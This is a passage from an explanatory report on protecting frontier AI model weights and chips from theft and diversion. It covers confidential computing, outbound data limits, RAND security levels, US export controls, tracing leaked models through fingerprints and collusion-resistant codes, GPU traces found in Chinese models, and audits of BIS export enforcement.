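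The approved program could also leak the weights itself. Attestation shows that a machine is running a particular program, but not that the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that both the laboratory and the partner be able to read the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, which lets each party compile the code separately and check that the resulting programs are identical. Without this check, whichever party builds the program could add a leak during compilation.

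Physical access to the machine weakens all these protections, so they are more reliable in a well-guarded data centre than on the premises of a customer the laboratory doesn't trust.

Confidential computing protects the weights file but doesn't control who uses the model. A partner could sell a banned customer access to the model on a machine that passes every check, without the weights ever leaving the protected area. The laboratory would still need customer checks and usage audits like those for rented compute.

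*Confidential Inference Systems* describes an optional arrangement in which customers encrypt their questions and only the protected program can read them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that this architecture appeals to laboratories because the same protections secure both the questions and the weights. But a laboratory that can't read the questions can't review them for signs of misuse. It could put an automatic filter inside the protected program, though customers would want to inspect the filter to see what it reports.

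It is unclear how widely laboratories use confidential computing for their best models. In 2025 Anthropic presented it as a set of tools it "can use", which does not mean that it already protects its models this way. The paper is a design guide and does not test a working system. Its co-author Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is a security company that advises AI laboratories, so it has relevant experience but also a commercial interest in the subject.

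### Limiting outbound data

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model gives. A laboratory can use this difference by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. The time needed to send a copy is:

time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters fill a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Sending the file takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

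Smaller file formats shorten these times. Developers often store each parameter in one byte or half a byte so that a model runs faster and needs less memory. The model usually loses some accuracy but remains useful.

| Bytes per parameter | File size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 gigabytes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 1 | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 0.5 | 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

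A laboratory should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing, even if the file it stores is four times larger. Bigger models are better protected because they take longer to send. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion parameters. A model with 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about a year to send at 1 Mbit/s.

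Normal service can fit within a low limit on outgoing data speed if the model produces only text. A server generating 10,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters each) a second would send about 0.32 Mbit/s, before any overhead. But a site with 1,000 such servers would need about 320 Mbit/s, at which a 1-terabyte file could leave in seven hours. Large sites therefore also need to check what kind of data is leaving and where it is going. Images and video need much more capacity, so a speed limit helps less for models that produce them.

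The delay is useful only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. A 93-day transfer gives staff plenty of time, as long as they review unusual traffic at least every few weeks. The limit also has to be lifted for a real delivery. At 10 gigabits per second, a partner could receive the whole terabyte in about 13 minutes. A sensible precaution would be to have two people approve each delivery and to open the faster connection only for that transfer.

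Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had strengthened security for its Claude models, including by introducing preliminary limits on data leaving the secure environments where it keeps the weights. A partner's data centre would need its own limit, and the laboratory would need a way to check that the partner had not raised it.

### Carrying the weights by hand

An AI laboratory can also deliver weights by hand instead of over a network. In May 2025, OpenAI representatives and armed guards took the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with about 3,480 NVIDIA "superchips". OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*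 describes the agreement behind the delivery. Under it, OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and researchers at three national laboratories share the model.

Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet, which is the strictest possible limit on outbound data. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network. But the move cut off several research projects that had been using it.

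Hand delivery makes the chain of custody easier to record, because the laboratory knows who carried each drive and when the recipient signed for it. But the drives are extra copies of the weights, so someone has to return, wipe or destroy them. If the laboratory encrypted the drives and sent the key by another route, losing a drive would not expose the weights.

Machines on a closed network can't reach a key server in California, so the key release described earlier has to run from a server on site. The AI laboratory also can't revoke access remotely or see the logs as they are written, so it has to rely on the customer's guards, administrators and records. That may be reasonable for a government weapons laboratory that already protects nuclear secrets, but few commercial customers have comparable security. Each new version of the model would also need another delivery.

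### RAND's security levels and laboratories' promises

Discussions of how well to protect weights often use a scale that RAND, a US research organisation, published in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a laboratory should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers |
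| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5. The protected area must resist physical attacks, the encryption key must originate and stay inside it, and experts must audit and sign the program in advance. In effect, the key server must be in the third location, inside the protected area. A laboratory that uses its cloud partner's ordinary key service would not meet this standard, even if it encrypts every file. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team that searches for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

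The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* referred to RAND's levels. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard used its own definition of the attackers it was meant to stop. That definition included criminal groups and ordinary insiders but excluded "sophisticated insiders", a category that covers people with continuing access to the systems that process weights.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters when a laboratory delivers weights through a partner. Critics have asked whether a cloud company's executives count as such insiders, since they could direct the staff who control the machines. If they do, the standard offers little protection against the partner itself. Otherwise, the laboratory has to show that the partner could not copy the weights even if its management wanted to. Confidential computing could provide evidence of this, but a contract alone could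 not.

A laboratory that meets security level 4 (SL4) in its own buildings but sends the same weights to a partner at SL2 gives attackers an easier target. A useful commitment would therefore specify which security level applies at each partner's sites, who controls the encryption keys and who checks compliance.

### The end of the US export control on weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created the first US export control written for model weights, under classification 4E091. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about a month of training on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that a laboratory would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and that BIS would have presumed denial for many destinations. The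 control also applied to weights made abroad with certain US-controlled chips.

The control exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one. Each more powerful open release would therefore have raised the threshold at which closed models were controlled. When BIS wrote the rule, it did not think any existing model qualified.

Holland & Knight explain that the November 2026 rule removed 4E091 and the related rule on foreign-made weights. This had little immediate effect because the Bureau of Industry and Security had never enforced either, but a laboratory that uses a foreign partner no longer has to plan for this licence.

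The US government can still try to control a particular company's models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block foreign users alone at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5.

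The letter cited the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and did not depend on 4E091. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, which contradicts advice BIS gave in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown call a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, and an Anthropic customer sued to overturn it.

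Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the models' diversion risks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

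4E091 applied to the file, so a laboratory could have avoided it by keeping the weights at home and serving foreign customers over the internet. The June letter also blocked this remote access, even though those customers could not have copied the file. A laboratory planning to serve a model through foreign partners therefore needs a way to separate users by nationality and location, so that it can comply with a sudden restriction on some without cutting off the rest.

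## Tracing a leaked model to its recipient

Confidential computing makes weights harder to copy, but not every partner uses it, and some copies will leak anyway. The supplier then wants to know whose copy leaked. In the two best-known cases, whether the supplier could find out depended on what it had done before delivery.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and those whom Meta approved accepted a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

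Meta knew whom it had approved, but every researcher received the same files, so nothing in the leaked copy showed which researcher it came from. The company never publicly named a source. It sent takedown notices for pages that helped people download the files, but other copies kept spreading. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a compressed 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models made by the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old model. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but he did not name the customer or demand that the file be removed.

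Mensch also didn't explain how Mistral had found the source. The watermark may have identified it, but Mistral also had far fewer suspects than Meta because it had given the model to only a few customers.

Documented leaks through partners in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. This is weak evidence that partners have kept their copies safe, because a supplier that traced a leak privately would have little reason to announce it.

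### How a recipient mark works

A recipient mark, which researchers usually call a fingerprint, is a hidden difference that the supplier places in each recipient's copy of the model. The supplier can slightly change some of the weights, in a different pattern for each copy, or train each copy to give fixed replies to secret prompts chosen for that copy.

The choice affects how the supplier can test a suspect model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes tests that require the weights from tests that only require sending the model prompts. Anyone could download Miqu and examine its weights, but if a partner secretly sells access to a copy, the supplier can only send it prompts and examine the answers.

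Models also have natural traits that can identify them without any added mark. *iSeal* (2025) warns that anyone can derive such traits from a model and then falsely claim to own it. The traits also can't show which recipient leaked a model, because every recipient's copy has the same ones.

The largest set of prompt marks comes from Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They create each mark as follows:

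1. A language model writes an ordinary-looking English prompt, 16 tokens long.
2. The model that will carry the mark ranks every possible next token by probability. The supplier passes over the likeliest tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability.
3. The supplier picks one of the next three tokens at random as the set reply. It is a sensible reply but an uncommon one, with an average probability of 1.4%.
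4. The supplier trains the copy to give that reply. During training it mixes in ordinary text and keeps pulling the weights back towards their original values, so that the rest of the model changes little.

### The risk of accusing the wrong recipient

To test a suspect model, the supplier sends it a recipient's secret prompts and counts how many of its answers match the set replies. Some will match by luck, but a model that never learned the mark has at most a one-in-three chance of matching on each prompt, because the supplier picked each set reply at random from three candidates.

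Let M be the number of prompts, k the number of candidate replies and m the number of matches that the supplier requires before it accuses anyone. Nasery and colleagues show that:

false-accusation rate ≤ e^(−2(m − M/k)² ÷ M)

Suppose each of 1,000 recipients has 100 marks of its own and the supplier requires 60 matches to accuse one. With k = 3, the exponent is −2 × (60 − 33.3)² ÷ 100, or about −14.2. The chance of wrongly accusing a given recipient is then at most one in 1.5 million. If the supplier tests all 1,000 recipients, the chance of accusing any innocent one is at most about one in 1,500.

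More marks allow a lower threshold. With 1,000 marks in each copy, the supplier could require only 450 matches and still keep the overall risk below one in 600 million. It could then trace a copy that had lost half its marks.

### How many marks a model can hold, and how many survive

Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 marks into Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, without significantly lowering its benchmark score. Earlier methods either reduced quality after a few hundred marks at most or relied on nonsense prompts that a host could easily filter out.

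They then trained marked models further on other data, as a recipient might do for its own purposes. With 1,024 marks, the results were:

| Set reply | Training limits changes to the rest of the model | Benchmark score | Marks that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible but uncommon token | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible but uncommon token | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

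The last two rows show that protecting the model's quality means losing about a fifth of the marks. With 8,192 marks, just over 60% survived, a smaller share but still about 5,000 marks.

A recipient might also merge its copy with another model, usually by averaging their weights. *MergePrint* (2024) presents marks designed to survive this. It also reports a test in which the first mark kept working after others were added, up to 20 in all, so a thief can't simply overwrite the supplier's mark by adding more.

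Compression rounds the weights to fewer digits, which should mostly affect marks whose set reply is only slightly more likely than another token. Miqu was compressed when it leaked and Mistral still recognised it, but this is weak evidence of how well marks survive compression in general, because it is a single case and the mark's role in it is unknown.

### Why comparing copies defeats simple marks

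If only one recipient leaks, a short mark is enough. Ten positions, each with two possible versions, give 1,024 combinations, so each of 1,000 recipients can have a different mark. But recipients who collude can compare their copies and see where they differ.

Suppose two recipients have the marks 0011 and 0101. Their copies agree in the first and last positions and differ in the middle two. The pair can mix the middle positions to make a copy marked 0001 or 0111, and either mark may belong to an innocent recipient. Laarhoven and de Weger (2013), in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited*, note that no code of fixed length can trace two or more colluders with certainty. A longer code can make the chance of error as small as the supplier likes.

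Dan Boneh and James Shaw built the first practical codes of this kind in the 1990s. They relied on what researchers call the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ. In 2003 Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code, whose length grows with the square of the number of colluders. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, describe an improved version that works like this:

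1. For each position, the supplier draws a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each recipient's copy gets a 1 in that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a copy leaks, the supplier reads its mark and compares it with every recipient's.
4. A recipient gains points where its mark matches the leaked one and loses points where it doesn't. Rare symbols count for more.
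5. The supplier accuses every recipient whose total passes a threshold.

For example, if p is 0.1, a recipient with a 1 gains 3 points if the leaked copy also has a 1 and loses 3 if it has a 0. A recipient with a 0 gains or loses only a third of a point. An innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel out on average, while at least one colluder's total keeps rising.

### A code for 1,000 recipients

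The number of positions needed is:

length = d × c² × ln(n ÷ ε)

Here n is the number of recipients, c is the size of the largest coalition the supplier wants to trace, ε is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent, and d is a constant that depends on the version of the code.

Take 1,000 recipients, coalitions of up to three and an ε of 0.001. Then n ÷ ε is one million, and its natural logarithm is about 13.8. The symmetric version of the code, in which both 0s and 1s count towards the score, has a proven constant of 23.79 for any coalition of two or more:

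23.79 × 3² × 13.8155 ≈ 2,958 positions

The threshold for an accusation is about 334 points. The chance that the supplier accuses none of the three colluders is at most one in a million.

With Tardos's original constant of 100, the code would need about 12,434 positions. Laarhoven and de Weger also prove a constant of 4.93, but only for very large coalitions, so it doesn't apply to a coalition of three. Other designs achieve a constant below 5 in some cases with small coalitions, which would reduce the length to under about 620 positions.

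Preparing for six colluders instead of three would quadruple the length to about 11,800. Doubling the number of recipients would add only 5%. The supplier should therefore put more effort into estimating how many recipients could plausibly collude than into estimating the total number of recipients.

### Applying the codes to models

Tardos wrote the code for content such as films, where pirates splice together versions of each scene. A model's weights have ample room for 2,958 positions, but the marking assumption fits them less well because further training changes weights everywhere, including where the colluders' copies agree. The proof doesn't cover those changes, so the supplier would need a longer code and tests on real models.

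Prompts raise a different problem, because colluders who run several copies side by side can refuse to answer any question on which the copies disagree. A refusal gives neither a 0 nor a 1, and the code requires one or the other in every position.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) deals with this by giving each pair of copies at least two marks in common. This takes N(N − 1) marks for N copies, or 999,000 for 1,000 recipients. Each copy would hold 1,998 of them, which is feasible. Giving every group of three its own marks would not be feasible, because 1,000 recipients can form about 166 million such groups.

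Nasery and colleagues instead assign each mark to a random subset of copies. In their test with 2,048 copies, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given mark. With more than about 2,048 marks in total, or roughly 500 in each copy, they could almost always identify at least one member of a coalition of three.

By a rough calculation, three colluding recipients' copies would have about 29 of the 2,048 marks in common (0.243³ × 2,048). The colluders can't detect those 29, because all three copies give the same reply. An innocent recipient's copy would contain only about seven of them, so the guilty copies stand out.

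The number of marks needed for a guaranteed result rises steeply as coalitions grow. Nasery and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because running four copies costs four times as much as running one. That argument is weaker for colluders who merge their copies into a single file. Nasery and colleagues leave for later work the case where colluders both compare copies and train them further.

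Several papers address recipients who merge their copies to remove the identifying marks. *BlackCATT* (2026) finds that ordinary marks do not survive averaging, and trains its own marks against simulated groups of colluders. These marks mostly survived another attack, in which colluders build a model by taking layers at random from each copy. According to the paper, a determined colluder would probably try other ways of removing them. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) marks copies of an image model so that combining them produces an unusable model. Colluders could still leak one intact copy, but the supplier could trace it to its recipient.

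*ZK-Trace* (2026) describes a system for tracing leaked copies of models that detect interference with satellite navigation. The system identified the right recipient in all 100 trials per dataset with ten recipients and in all 400 trials with 40. It traced every pair of colluders tested, but traced larger coalitions less often. These results are good for small groups, but they do not show that a laboratory could trace three colluders among 1,000 users of a large language model.

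### What a licence can add

A mark identifies which partner's copy leaked, but not who took it. An employee, a contractor or a burglar could have taken the file from that partner. A licence can give the supplier the right to find out who did.

The supplier's contract with a partner can ban redistribution, limit the number of copies and name the machines that may hold them. It can also require the partner to keep access logs, report a suspected loss within days and let an auditor see the records. If a mark in the leaked copy identifies one partner out of 1,000, the auditor can then check which of its staff opened the file in the weeks before the leak. Few partners would volunteer those logs after an accusation, so the supplier needs to secure the right to inspect them before delivery.

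The partner also needs protection, because the supplier knows every mark and could fabricate a match. Before delivery, the supplier could give an independent party a hash of the full list of marks, which would reveal any later change to the list. The contract could also specify the test and the threshold for a match. *Hey, That's My Model!* uses cryptography to make false claims computationally infeasible, and *ZK-Trace* lets a third party check the evidence against a registry.

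Each test through a public service also risks revealing the prompts to the host, which could then block them. Nasery and colleagues advise treating each mark as useless after one test. If each test used 100 prompts, one per mark, 24,576 marks would be enough for 245 tests.

Licence terms offer much less protection once the weights are public, because they bind the partner that signed them but not a stranger who downloads the file from a file-sharing network. The supplier can still seek penalties from the partner, though these won't undo the leak. It might also claim copyright against the stranger, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all.

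A mark also works only if the supplier can find a suspect model to test, which it could not do if a government or company used the stolen weights privately.

### Traces of the GPU in released weights

Weights can also contain accidental traces of the hardware that produced them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found patterns matching Blackwell GPUs in six models from four Chinese companies, as described in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (12 November 2026). Blackwell exports to China need a US licence, and nobody has reported one.

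The inference starts from a step before training, when software fills the model with random-looking starting values. A number called a seed determines these values, so the same seed and settings always produce the same ones. The GPU splits this work among thousands of threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has.

Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, compares this to people filling a row of boxes. If there are 48 people, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. If there are 40, the same person puts the same numbers in boxes 1, 41 and 81. The positions therefore reveal the number of workers:

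| Chip | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (the standard server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training overwrites most starting values but leaves some almost unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the ones that best reproduced the surviving values, then tested those on values he had left out of the search.

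The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation, and the best accidental match in a search that large should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes how DePue tested some of the matches on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced the surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values.

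AMD's MI300X can produce the same layouts if its operator switches off about half of its 304 compute units. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue ruled this out by checking 377 values that the two companies' chips calculate differently. The NVIDIA result matched 363 of them and the AMD result matched none. He could not rule out AMD for the other five models, but considers it very unlikely because a laboratory would have had to set up a whole cluster in this odd way. The United States also restricts exports of the AMD chip to China.

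Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* quotes DePue as saying that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he didn't name, checked the results. As of mid-November, the public code covered only some of the models, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

### What the traces show about diversion

The finding is strong evidence that the starting values were created on Blackwell chips, especially for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It is weaker evidence of where the models were trained, because a laboratory can create the starting values on one system and train on another. DePue makes this distinction in his report, but in a post on X he calls the evidence "conclusive" and refers to the GPU that trained each model (quoted in The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier*, 2026).

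The six models may come from fewer than six training runs, because Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as its Kimi K3 and is probably a further-trained version of it. DePue estimates that each of the other five was trained on 500 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs for roughly two to three months, assuming that the chips that created the starting values also did the training. Together, the five would have used about 6,600 to 9,250 GPUs, or roughly 3% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. That share is too small for the traces to confirm or refute the estimate.

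The pattern a chip leaves also doesn't show where the chip was or who owned it, because a smuggled B200 in Shanghai would leave the same pattern as a rented one in Malaysia. Smuggling and renting are both plausible. Kasanmascheff reports that in July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had both acquired servers with GB300s and used GB300s in Thailand.

The difference matters legally because renting Blackwell chips abroad was apparently lawful for Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. However, BIS's 50% test may have covered some rentals.

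Rentals on the scale DePue estimates would now generally need a licence. Even the smallest of his central estimates, 500 B200s for MiniMax-M3, comes to 18 million TPP, above the 12-million threshold. Investigators would still need a data centre's customer records and allocation logs, or the chips' serial numbers, to tell a rental from smuggling.

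## Acting on a missing chip or a leaked model

Finding a gap in an inventory, or a mark identifying the original recipient of a leaked file, does not stop further diversion until somebody acts on it. Auditors who examined BIS in 2026 found that its staff often failed to act, even after officers had visited a foreign buyer and reported a problem.

### Steps after a discrepancy

Suppose inspectors at a data centre in Malaysia cannot find one of the servers in their sample, which should contain eight H100s. A sensible response has seven steps:

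1. **Preserve the evidence.** The inspectors copy the inventory, access logs and camera footage before telling the operator which server is missing. They also tell the operator in writing to keep its other records. According to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, the EAR require companies to keep export records for five years, and a BIS case can take nearly that long.
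2. **Rule out error.** The operator gets perhaps ten days to produce the server, a repair record or a delivery note.
3. **Stop further deliveries.** Suppliers hold new orders until someone outside the sales team accepts the explanation. Super Micro's pause in 2024 did not end the alleged diversion, because the company later resumed shipments.
4. **Notify.** The operator tells its supplier, and the supplier tells BIS. A company that reports its own violation may get a lower penalty.
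5. **Investigate.** BIS finds the last handover that both sides signed, then checks the buyer's other deliveries.
6. **Sanction.** BIS or a court penalises whoever diverted the server, and anyone who knowingly helped.
7. **Correct the procedure.** The supplier works out which check should have caught the diversion and changes it for every customer.

Suppliers could start the hold while the operator is still looking for paperwork, because a ten-day delay costs an honest buyer little.

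### Favourable, unfavourable and unverified

BIS gives each end-use check one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the end user is complying fully with the licence and the export rules. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate, could not be found or could not show what had happened to the goods.

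An unverified rating needs consequences of its own, because otherwise refusing an inspection would be safer than failing one. For example, an operator that has secretly sold 100 chips expects an unfavourable rating if inspectors get in, so its best choice is to refuse the inspection if an unverified rating has no consequences.

Suppliers should hold deliveries as soon as BIS rates an operator unverified. If the operator still hasn't allowed a full check after, say, 60 days, BIS could treat the rating as unfavourable. An honest operator can end the hold by letting the inspectors in. BIS should make an exception when the operator is not at fault, for example when the local government blocks the visit.

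After an unverified rating, BIS staff are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list, which flags licence applicants for closer screening, and they may nominate it for the public Unverified List. The audits found that staff often did neither.

### The inspector general's two audits

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. For fiscal years 2020 to 2024, BIS approved 642 checks against about 9.3 million exports, or one for every 14,600 exports. Many of those exports were probably harmless goods that BIS would have no reason to check.

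Of the 642 checks, 99 had stayed open for months or years. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, and those 23 concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The public version of the audit leaves out what the goods were, so it is unclear whether any were AI chips.

BIS had carried out most of the other 76 checks, but staff had not yet rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this after a favourable result and five days after any other. Half of the 76 checks had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, staff failed to open preliminary investigations after five checks and failed to add Chinese parties to the watch list after 13 checks with unsatisfactory results.

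A supervisor partly blamed the case-management software, which cannot send reminders, so officials have to open each record to see whether it is overdue. BIS management learned of the backlog from the auditors.

BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations, which were to have supervisors follow each end-use check until it closes and to report overdue checks to the assistant secretary. But it rejected the finding that it had not taken adequate action, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. The inspector general replied that the checks are the main way BIS confirms that goods have not been diverted.

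The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Eight specialists chose which shipments to check. None carried out a risk assessment, and most did not know or use the bureau's main targeting guidelines. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years.

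Of the 676 checks, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The follow-up was poor:

| Rating | What staff should have done | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable (38) | Open a preliminary investigation | Missing for 7 |
| Unverified (94) | Add the company to the watch list within days | Done on time for 26, late for 53 and not at all for 15 |
| Unverified (94) | Consider a nomination to the Unverified List | 8 added, and staff said they should have nominated companies in 19 other checks |

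The longest delay in adding a company to the watch list was 706 days. In one case, a company ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

Only 5.6% of the checks were unfavourable. BIS argued that the checks worked because almost 20% were unfavourable or unverified, but most of these were checks that officers could not complete. BIS also pointed out that it had just 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. Having so few staff is a good reason for making few checks, but it does less to explain why BIS failed to add a name to a list.

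BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It rejected a cost study of automated targeting tools because it was already working on such tools, and the inspector general counted that recommendation as met. BIS also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that a target would make staff rush. The inspector general asked it to reconsider, since BIS already sets annual targets. BIS could use the sampling formula for data centres to calculate how many shipments to check, based on the size of the loss it wants to detect.

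An earlier audit in 2020 also found inconsistent targeting and checks left open for years. BIS promised written procedures, but the guides it produced covered only data entry. That is a reason to wait for results before relying on the agency's new promises.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a diverter makes a gain of G if nobody catches it. If it is caught, which happens with probability p, it loses the gain and pays a penalty of F. Its average profit is:

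(1 − p) × G − p × F

Diversion stops paying when this is less than zero, which means:

F > G(1 − p) ÷ p

| Chance of being caught and penalised | Penalty needed to deter diversion |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 19 times the gain |
| 10% | More than 9 times |
| 25% | More than 3 times |
| 50% | More than the gain |
| 75% | More than a third of the gain |

Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of smuggled computing power is detected, in which case a penalty would have to exceed three times the gain to deter smuggling. But detection does not always lead to punishment. If only half of the detected cases end in a penalty, the chance of a penalty falls to 12.5%, and the penalty has to exceed seven times the gain. Of the 290 cases BIS opened on Russia and Belarus during the audit period, it had closed seven. The rest may still lead to penalties, since a case generally takes four to five years.

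BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction (Grunewald, 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*). A 20% profit, assumed here for illustration, on the $7.6 million order in the Earthmade case would be $1.52 million. If the diverter had a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4.6 million to deter them. The legal maximum of $15.2 million would deter them as long as the chance of paying it was above about 9%.

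Actual penalties are much smaller than the law allows for large schemes. Grunewald puts the median annual total for all US export violations since 1996 at $13 million, adjusted for inflation, though the total reached hundreds of millions in a few years. For comparison, $13 million would buy about 46 H100 servers. At the same 20% profit, the $2.5 billion of sales in the Super Micro case would have earned $500 million. With a 25% chance of being caught, deterring those sales would have taken a penalty of more than $1.5 billion.

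Fines fail against shell companies because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a shell with $50,000 in assets handled the $7.6 million order, the fine would deter its owner only if the chance of being caught was above 97%. If the owner had already moved the profit elsewhere, no fine on the company would deter them. Many resellers also have no US presence, so collecting a fine may require a foreign government's help.

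Prison works better against the people behind a shell company, if the authorities can arrest them. A supplier could also ask a new buyer for a deposit, refundable once the buyer has passed several inspections. With a 25% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be 60% of the order's price, which few honest buyers could afford. With a 75% chance, it would be about 7%. More inspections are therefore probably more practical than raising penalties further.

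### Trade blacklisting

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without a trial, and the listing binds every supplier of US-controlled goods, including intermediaries. On 23 November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies. By default, it will refuse applications for licences to supply them.

Large shipments of NVIDIA hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary in the 17 months between NVIDIA's own block and the listing. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days.

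Politics can also cause delays. Before adding Megaspeed, BIS had added nobody to its trade blacklist since October 2025, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. To avoid raising tensions with Beijing, the administration had held off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the Megaspeed listing has a gap because BIS left out a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology, such as NVIDIA's chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan. BIS replies that supplying advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever they are made. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, from Tom's Hardware, supports BIS on this point, because a separate worldwide rule already covers these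 chips. The footnote could still matter for less powerful chips.

A blacklisting can also hit a company that has done nothing wrong. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which denies any diversion and plans to challenge the listing. A smuggler can open a new company under another name, so blacklisting works best against firms with buildings, customers and a reputation to lose.

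### Refusing repairs and disabling chips

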